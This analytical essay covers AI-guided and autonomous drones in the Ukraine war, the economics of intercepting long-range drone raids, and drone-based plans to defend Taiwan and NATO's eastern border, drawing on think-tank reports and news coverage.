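Drones also regularly fly in combat without satellite signals. Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by comparing what their cameras see with stored images of the terrain, on routes that can have more than 1,000 waypoints. Attackers and defenders can both use the same technology to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) described cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a marked area without GPS. One operator supervises the group and takes manual control only in the final minutes. A battalion using the system doubled its deliveries within a month.

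It is harder to establish how often software chooses the target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that AI-equipped drones still generally needed a person to choose it. The best test case since then is the Hornet, an American-made drone that costs about $5,000 and can fly up to 200 km. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, most with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

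With "AI targeting", a person may still choose the target. Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. An operator placed a cursor over a vehicle and confirmed it, and the software handled the rest of the attack. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws partly on Russian analyses of wreckage, similarly describes software that flags possible targets for an operator to choose from. It also relays reports of misses when the software failed to allow for small obstacles. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select its own target. These accounts are consistent if the drone can choose a target itself but crews normally do so. For strikes deep inside Russia, DroneXL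 found that Ukraine deliberately leaves the choice to people because the drones spend hours over civilian areas.

Russia's V2U is a stronger case of a drone that picks targets in combat. Ukrainians who examined V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 found no modem or other external communication system, so no operator could have directed them in flight. An onboard computer picks out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and movement. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Western developers are testing something similar. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target within limits set by a human-drawn map.

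In a true swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises the routine use of the word for any large raid. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and may recognise one another by marks on their wings, but Bondar says this is an inference. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. However, V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

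Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. The cargo drones are an example if flying in a group under one operator counts as swarming. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that the American company Auterion demonstrated in a Maryland field. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives flew the last 200 m to a tank, but the operator had picked all five aiming points. By late 2026, drones regularly flew in groups, but there was little firm evidence of them hunting together without a person directing them.

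### Who gains if jamming stops working

The defender's case builds on Hammes's point that attackers have to move. A jammer on a vehicle no longer protects it from a drone that locks on from 400 m away. Software that detects contrast and motion will find a moving vehicle much more easily than a soldier lying still under a thermal blanket. The software also makes a thin line easier to hold, because average crews can do the work of expert ones.

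The argument that drones favour the attacker rests on what they can do behind the front line. Russia at Pokrovsk and Ukraine near Lyman both gained ground by cutting off the defenders' supplies and hunting their drone crews. AI guidance makes this easier and makes it possible at much greater distances. The deputy commander of the Hornet crew's detachment told Okunev that the unit now hits as many targets in a day as it used to in a week, although he credits better tactics, experience and intelligence as well as the drone. An attacker with thousands of Hornets could isolate a sector without first getting close to it.

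The balance between attack and defence also depends on which signals become resistant to jamming. Camera-guided drones are most useful against moving targets. Satellite-guided weapons fly to fixed coordinates, so they are more useful against bunkers and other prepared positions. Russian glide bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), which helps the attacker.

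AI guidance probably helps the defender more in the last few kilometres before the front line, where both sides have to supply their troops but only the attacker also has to advance. Further back, it favours whichever side has more drones and better crews, whether or not that side is attacking. This judgement is tentative because the effect of AI guidance is hard to separate from other causes. Hornet strikes multiplied in the same months that Russia's advance slowed, but Russia had also just lost access to Starlink.

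### Long-range strikes

Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres change the balance differently. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran in 2022, along with the technology to make them, and now mass-produces its own versions. A Shahed-type drone explodes when it hits its target, often a power station or factory, which cannot move or hide.

Long-range strikes favour the side that launches more of them, because the defender has to protect every important site while the attacker can concentrate on one. Between 16 April and 2 May 2026, Ukraine hit the oil terminal at Tuapse, on Russia's Black Sea coast, four times. On 29 April it hit an oil pumping station near Perm, 1,500 km from the border, and burned six of its ten storage tanks. According to a Reuters analysis cited by the Kyiv Independent, such strikes made Russia cut oil output by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April. Russia's oil revenue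 was still higher than a year earlier, because the war in Iran had raised prices and the United States had temporarily waived some sanctions.

Surprise favours whoever strikes first. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries it had smuggled close to Russian airbases, including one in Siberia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia had parked the bombers in the open and was not expecting an attack from inside its territory. A second attempt would be much harder, because Russia can now search lorries and disperse its aircraft.

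Iran used the same advantage against a much richer opponent in 2026. Its Shaheds did more than $1 billion of damage to US facilities in the Gulf, a sum that would buy over 28,000 of the most basic models at the price reported by the Kyiv Independent. By March, more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone to the region to help stop the drones.

None of these attacks took territory. They can weaken an army by burning its fuel or destroying its bombers, but the effect takes months to reach the front.

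### Interceptors and the cost of a raid

Ukraine increasingly shoots down Shaheds with interceptor drones, cheap drones built to destroy other drones in the air. Russia launched 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and Ukraine's air force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them, or 94 percent. An adviser to the defence minister said interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent.

One common interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,300, while a basic Shahed costs at least $35,000. Dividing one by the other gives the number of interceptors Ukraine can use per kill before it spends more than Russia:

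$$\frac{35{,}000}{2{,}300} \approx 15$$

A crew that needs three interceptors per kill spends $6,900 to destroy a $35,000 drone. Air defence missiles, by contrast, often cost far more than the drones they shoot down.

The sum leaves out the radars that find the drones, the crews on duty every night and the damage done by drones that get through. If all 1,567 drones cost $35,000 each, the raid cost Russia about $55 million. The 94 that got through would have needed to do an average of about $580,000 of damage each to match that, which is a small amount for a hit on a power station.

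Many of the drones were probably much cheaper decoys. If a decoy costs, say, $5,000, Ukraine would break even using only two interceptors against it. Including decoys in the count also makes the defence look better than it is. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, 17 percent of all the drones Russia launched in December 2025 hit something, but 28 percent of the strike drones did. If decoys never count as hits, these figures imply that about 61 percent of the drones launched were strike drones. With the same mix in May 2026, the 94 that got through would be about 10 percent of the strike drones, instead of 6 percent of the total.

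The institute's figures also suggest that large raids don't always overwhelm a defence. In 2025 the hit rate fell to 5 percent in some large raids and deep attacks, but reached 40 to 50 percent on days with 100 to 200 drones. At a 45 percent hit rate, 150 drones would score about 68 hits, while 800 drones at 5 percent would score 40. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller raid on a city near the front gives the defenders less warning.

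Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of them in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Zelensky, citing Russian internal documents, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. In October, Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported that Ukraine had since shot down some jet drones with automated gun turrets.

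Future attackers might also dodge. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated a swarm that flies at a valuable target while a second swarm comes out to meet it. Every drone can shoot, and its chance of a kill falls with distance. The attackers steer around the defenders. In one run with 40 identically armed drones on each side, the attackers destroyed all the defenders and the target. The researchers found that the defence needs about twice as many drones as an "effective" number of attackers:

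$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx 5\,e^{-1.8R_d/R_a}\,N_a\left(\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_d}\right)^{0.6}$$

Here $N_a$ is the actual number of attackers, $R$ is weapon range and $\lambda$ is rate of fire, with subscripts $a$ for attackers and $d$ for defenders. With equal weapons, 50 attackers require about 83 defenders. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces that to about 55, while increasing their range by half reduces it to about 34. The formula holds only when the defenders' range is at least about 60 percent of the attackers'. When the defenders' range is very short, the effective number of attackers rises 10- to 100-fold, probably because the attackers can steer around the defenders and stay out of range.

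The model contains no decoys, jamming or guns on the ground, and the defenders always know where the attackers are. Clark and colleagues never varied the distance at which the attackers swerve, and they stress that their results describe the model, which nobody has yet checked against real drones. The simulated defenders can also fire repeatedly, whereas an interceptor like the Sting has almost no weapon range and destroys itself along with its target. The Sting can still catch a Shahed, largely because most Shaheds fly a set route and don't evade.

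## Plans to defend Taiwan and NATO's eastern border with drones

To invade Taiwan, China would have to ship an army across a strait about 180 km wide. Ships at sea are much easier to find than infantry in a tree line, and China has few amphibious ships, the kind built to land troops. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day of the Normandy invasion in 1944. China plans to add civilian ships, but these would be easy targets until troops had secured a landing area. The amphibious ships would therefore have to cross many times, and each one sunk would reduce the number of troops China could land on later crossings.

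The sea also causes problems for the defender. The FPV drones that help form the kill zone in Ukraine could reach only the last stretch of the crossing. Ukraine has received weapons by road and rail throughout the war, while Taiwan might have to fight with the weapons it had on the first day.

### A month of misery

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would make Chinese forces' lives "utterly miserable for a month", which would give him time "for the rest of everything". His predecessor, John Aquilino, had used the word "hellscape" in 2023.

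Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail* describes the plan as a delaying action. Carrier groups and missile units need weeks to reach the western Pacific, and the drones would hold up the invasion until they arrived. The plan doesn't require drones to defeat an invasion by themselves, and it could succeed even if China destroyed every drone, provided that took a month.

Paparo has also warned against copying Ukraine too closely. In November 2024 he pointed out that the Pacific is 8,000 miles across, far too large for small drones that can fly for an hour, according to Brookings' *Six takeaways from Commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo*. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) argued that US forces would have to operate from far away and so need long-range drones, which cost more than those in Ukraine. It suggested that the United States consider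 storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but acknowledged that this would be politically risky. It concluded that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan, and that China was better placed to use them than either the United States or Taiwan.

### A Taiwanese hellscape, layer by layer

Pettyjohn and Campbell also worked on the 2024 study. Their 2026 report gives the main role to Taiwan, whose troops are already within range, and divides the approach to the island into four layers.

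The outer layer runs from 80 km to 40 km offshore. In it, Taiwan would use attack drones with a range of at least 300 km, drone boats carrying 180 kg of explosives, underwater drones and cruise missiles. Chinese jamming would probably cut satellite navigation and long-distance links, so operators could not direct these weapons to particular ships. Taiwan would instead send them towards the fleet's approximate position, and they would attack any ship they found. The cameras that guide most drones in Ukraine would probably not work well enough at sea, so the aerial drones would need small radars.

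Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate how many ships a raid by 100 drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would disable or sink. They multiply the number of weapons by four probabilities: that the weapon works, that it gets through and hits, that it hits a ship no other weapon has hit, and that the hit disables or sinks the ship.

$$\text{Drones: } 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2.5$$

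$$\text{Missiles: } 50 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \approx 7.9$$

The raid therefore disables about ten ships, from a navy with more than 140 major surface warships. One missile does as much damage as six drones, but the drones are still good value. At $35,000 each, the price of a basic Shahed, the 40 drones needed to disable one ship would cost $1.4 million, not counting the radars. Missiles are also scarce. In 2020 the United States approved the sale of up to 400 Harpoons to Taiwan, enough for eight such raids.

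The probabilities are all rough assumptions. If the chance of getting through were half as high, the raid would disable five ships instead of ten. The calculation also leaves out Chinese decoys. China would probably surround its amphibious ships with militia boats carrying radar reflectors and false heat sources, and weapons that attack any ship would be wasted on these boats. If only one vessel in five were worth attacking, about two of the ten disabled would be. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this waste in exchange for a plan that works under jamming. Even a wasted drone can force a warship to fire one of its limited interceptors.

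In the middle layer, from 40 km to 5 km, the large ships would stop and launch landing craft protected only by guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Taiwan would lay mines in their path using heavy multirotor drones, drone boats and rockets, then attack the slowed columns with salvos of 15 to 20 drones from several directions. Taiwan would have to keep laying mines as China cleared them. Taiwan's current mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kg, too much for most drones, so it would have to develop mines weighing 50 to 100 kg.

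A landing craft would take about ten minutes to cross the last 5 km. The beaches are small, so only about 20 craft could approach at a time, and the defenders could see them. Their soldiers would fire short-range missiles, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and guided rockets, which cost $15,000 to $20,000. FPV drones would need terminal guidance in case the landing force brought its own jammers.

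On the beach, mines would block the exits while FPV drones, some guided by fibre-optic cable, attacked the invading infantry. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against using artillery there because the shells could set off Taiwan's own mines and clear a path for the attackers.

Much of the plan could fail before China's fleet sailed. China would open with thousands of air and missile strikes, and the plan relies on hiding from these strikes because Taiwan could not shoot down enough missiles to make a difference. China could then fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to look for drone and missile launchers. Taiwan's Patriot batteries would probably not last long, so the launcher crews would depend on mobile air defences that fire, move and hide. Taiwan has few of these. In February 2031, it is due to receive three of the medium-range systems that Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend.

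The 2026 report is much more optimistic than the 2024 study, concluding that Taiwan could defeat an invasion at the water's edge. But the two are compatible, because the 2026 report's design still relies heavily on mines, missiles and air defences, and describes a force that Taiwan has yet to buy.

### The Black Sea precedent

The nearest real test is in the Black Sea, where Ukraine, with almost no navy, pushed back a much stronger Russian fleet. Ukrainian and US officials say Ukraine sank the Russian flagship *Moskva* with Neptune anti-ship missiles in April 2022, while Russia blamed a fire. Ukraine's first known attack with drone boats came in October 2022, although some accounts credit one with sinking the *Moskva*. Over the next year and a half, drone boats and missiles sank or damaged enough ships that Russia moved most of its larger warships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther east.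 CNAS credits the combination of drone boats and missiles, and recommends that Taiwan buy both.

Ukraine has shown that cheap drone boats can sink warships, but this is weaker evidence that they can stop an invasion. Ukraine attacked over many months and could choose when to strike, often catching ships in port or with few escorts. A Chinese invasion fleet would sail together under fighter cover, and Taiwan would have only days to stop it. Russia also could not easily replace its losses, because Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships, whereas China has the world's largest navy and would be fighting just off its own coast.

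### How China sees it

China's defence ministry spokesman responded to the hellscape idea by saying that people who want to turn others' homes into hellscapes should be ready to go to hell first, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*. However, *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a US Naval War College study, found that many Chinese specialists respect the central idea of using cheap drones in large numbers. They suggest countering it with lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines.

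*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) reviews Chinese military and technical writing from 2020 to 2024. One article from May 2024 proposes a layered defence that looks rather like the hellscape, but is designed to stop drone swarms. Long-range artillery would attack launch sites and storage "nests" while the swarm is more than 200 km from its target. Jamming and air defence missiles would follow at 200 to 50 km, then microwave weapons, lasers and guns at closer range. Attacking the launch sites first makes sense, since both armies in Ukraine have learned to hunt drone crews.

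Chinese authors also want swarms. In a 2020 article, researchers at a Chinese military university gave them a role in each stage of an invasion. Drones would watch over the crossing, draw Taiwan's radars away from the main force and jam them, destroy hidden strongpoints and lead the advance inland. In July 2021 Chinese state television showed an amphibious brigade practising a landing with a swarm at the front, though a television report is poor evidence of what a unit can do in war. A US study reported by the Washington Times (2025) found no public evidence of any Chinese swarm prototype in full service with ordinary units.

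China might also use drones to enforce a blockade. In June 2024 a team led by an engineer from the Chinese military published simulations of a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed weapons. Beyond a certain number, adding more or better drones did not necessarily help, but a large and varied enough force could control the surrounding waters and keep outside help away. The simulations may well overstate what the drones could do. Still, geography would work against Taiwan in a blockade. The ships bringing it food and fuel would be few and visible, so drones could make supplying the island very dangerous, just as they could make landing on it.

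China would start with a large industrial advantage in either case. Ditter cites a US trade group's estimate that Chinese companies hold 90 percent of the international consumer drone market. The US Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* describes Chinese theorists who think cheap uncrewed systems can win through numbers, as long as costs stay low and supplies keep reaching the units. China is better placed than any other country to keep costs low.

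### What Taiwan is buying

Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that Taiwan can make only about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. Ukraine plans to make 10 million in 2026. In 2023, Taiwan's defence ministry wanted 7,700 military drones by 2028, according to the Taipei Times, but the government now aims to manufacture 180,000 a year by then. It is trying to avoid Chinese parts, which raises the cost.

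Most of the money has gone to large conventional weapons. Taiwan is building eight submarines for $16 billion and in 2019 moved to buy 66 F-16 fighters for $8.1 billion. Each fighter costs about $123 million, as much as some 3,500 Shahed-type drones. Supporters of the fighters can point out that China regularly sends aircraft towards Taiwan in peacetime, and that stockpiled drones cannot intercept them. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that the jets may have some value for this, but doubt they would survive long in a war.

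President Lai Ching-te has proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion. About NT$900 billion would reportedly go on American weapons and NT$300 billion on Taiwanese ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell want to shift more of the budget to drones made in Taiwan, partly because steady orders would give companies a reason to build factories. American weapons often arrive years late and might not arrive at all during a blockade.

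Some of the strongest claims for autonomous weapons come from the companies that sell them. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American defence company Anduril, argued in Taipei in August 2025 that large numbers of autonomous weapons could deter China from attacking. Anduril had just delivered its first Altius attack drones to Taiwan. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

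Pettyjohn and Campbell agree with Luckey about the value of large numbers of cheap drones, but they warn that even a large arsenal is not much use without clear doctrine and rigorous training. Taiwan's military still sees drones mainly as tools for reconnaissance and short-range attack, and its new training centre teaches mostly basic flying. Their warning is persuasive because Ukraine's crews needed years of war to reach their current level of skill.

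### American orders and deliveries

The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly with China in mind. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds.

The next programme on that scale is the Drone Dominance Program, worth $1.1 billion according to *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The Pentagon tests drones from competing companies and orders from the winners. In June 2026 it accepted the first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). All 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker were due by 25 August, but by then companies had delivered 13,440, or 60 percent, and only three of the 11 companies had finished.

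Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames the slow deliveries on a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones from cheap Chinese components, which US law bars the American military from using. The programme's planners expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade American companies to start making the parts. That may work eventually, but in a war over Taiwan everyone else would probably lose access to Chinese parts as well.

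In September the Pentagon announced plans to buy about 60,000 more drones after a second round of tests, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. It wants more than 200,000 in all by 2027. If the program's $1.1 billion covers all of them, they will cost an average of at most $5,500 each, compared with as little as $350 for a Ukrainian FPV drone. The drones are improving quickly. Only 24 percent of those in the first round flew 10 km, while all 11 models that took the long-distance test in the second round reached 15 km. A 15 km range would be useful to troops on a Taiwanese beach, but it is less than a tenth of the width of the strait.

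The weapons most relevant to a hellscape are arriving in much smaller numbers, and some have gone to the Middle East. In 2026 the Pentagon sent US forces there more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Over 24,000 of these were for shooting down or disabling drones, but the delivery also included about 1,300 long-range attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

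The US armed services are reorganising too. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered the Army to put drones in every division by the end of 2026, and the Army cancelled a new light tank. The Marine Corps had already given up all its tanks and created regiments to spread out across Pacific islands and fire missiles at ships. In January 2025 it added a team to develop FPV drone tactics.

### Europe's drone wall

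Ukraine's experience should apply more directly to NATO's eastern border, most of which is on land. The best-known European plan, however, is mainly about air defence. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and advanced NATO fighters shot some of them down. European leaders then called for a "drone wall", a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the border. The European Commission renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative that October and added drones that can strike ground targets. The Commission wanted the first parts working by the end of 2026 and the whole system by the end of 2027.

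Most of the money for the wall has to come from national governments, because it has no large budget of its own. Governments can borrow from a €150 billion EU loan scheme that covers many kinds of weapons. Poland has the largest share, about €44 billion. It is also spending 10 billion zloty on East Shield, a belt of fortifications, obstacles and surveillance along its borders with Russia and Belarus.

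Even a defence that stopped every incoming drone would not stop an army. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argued in August 2025 that NATO should not replace traditional firepower with drones. Ukraine relies on drones partly because it is short of soldiers and shells, and Russia has more practice at countering them than any other potential enemy. NATO's main advantage is air power, which neither side in Ukraine has been able to use freely.

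The fighting in Ukraine supports much of this objection, because drones there need mines, artillery and infantry to help stop an attack. The countries on the border seem to agree, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

Drones could also help Russia isolate the Baltic states. Their only land link to the rest of NATO is the Suwałki corridor, a strip about 65 km wide between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A drone with the Hornet's range of 200 km could reach every road through it from either side. If Russia used such drones as it did at Pokrovsk, the Baltic states might have to fight for weeks with the troops and ammunition they already had.
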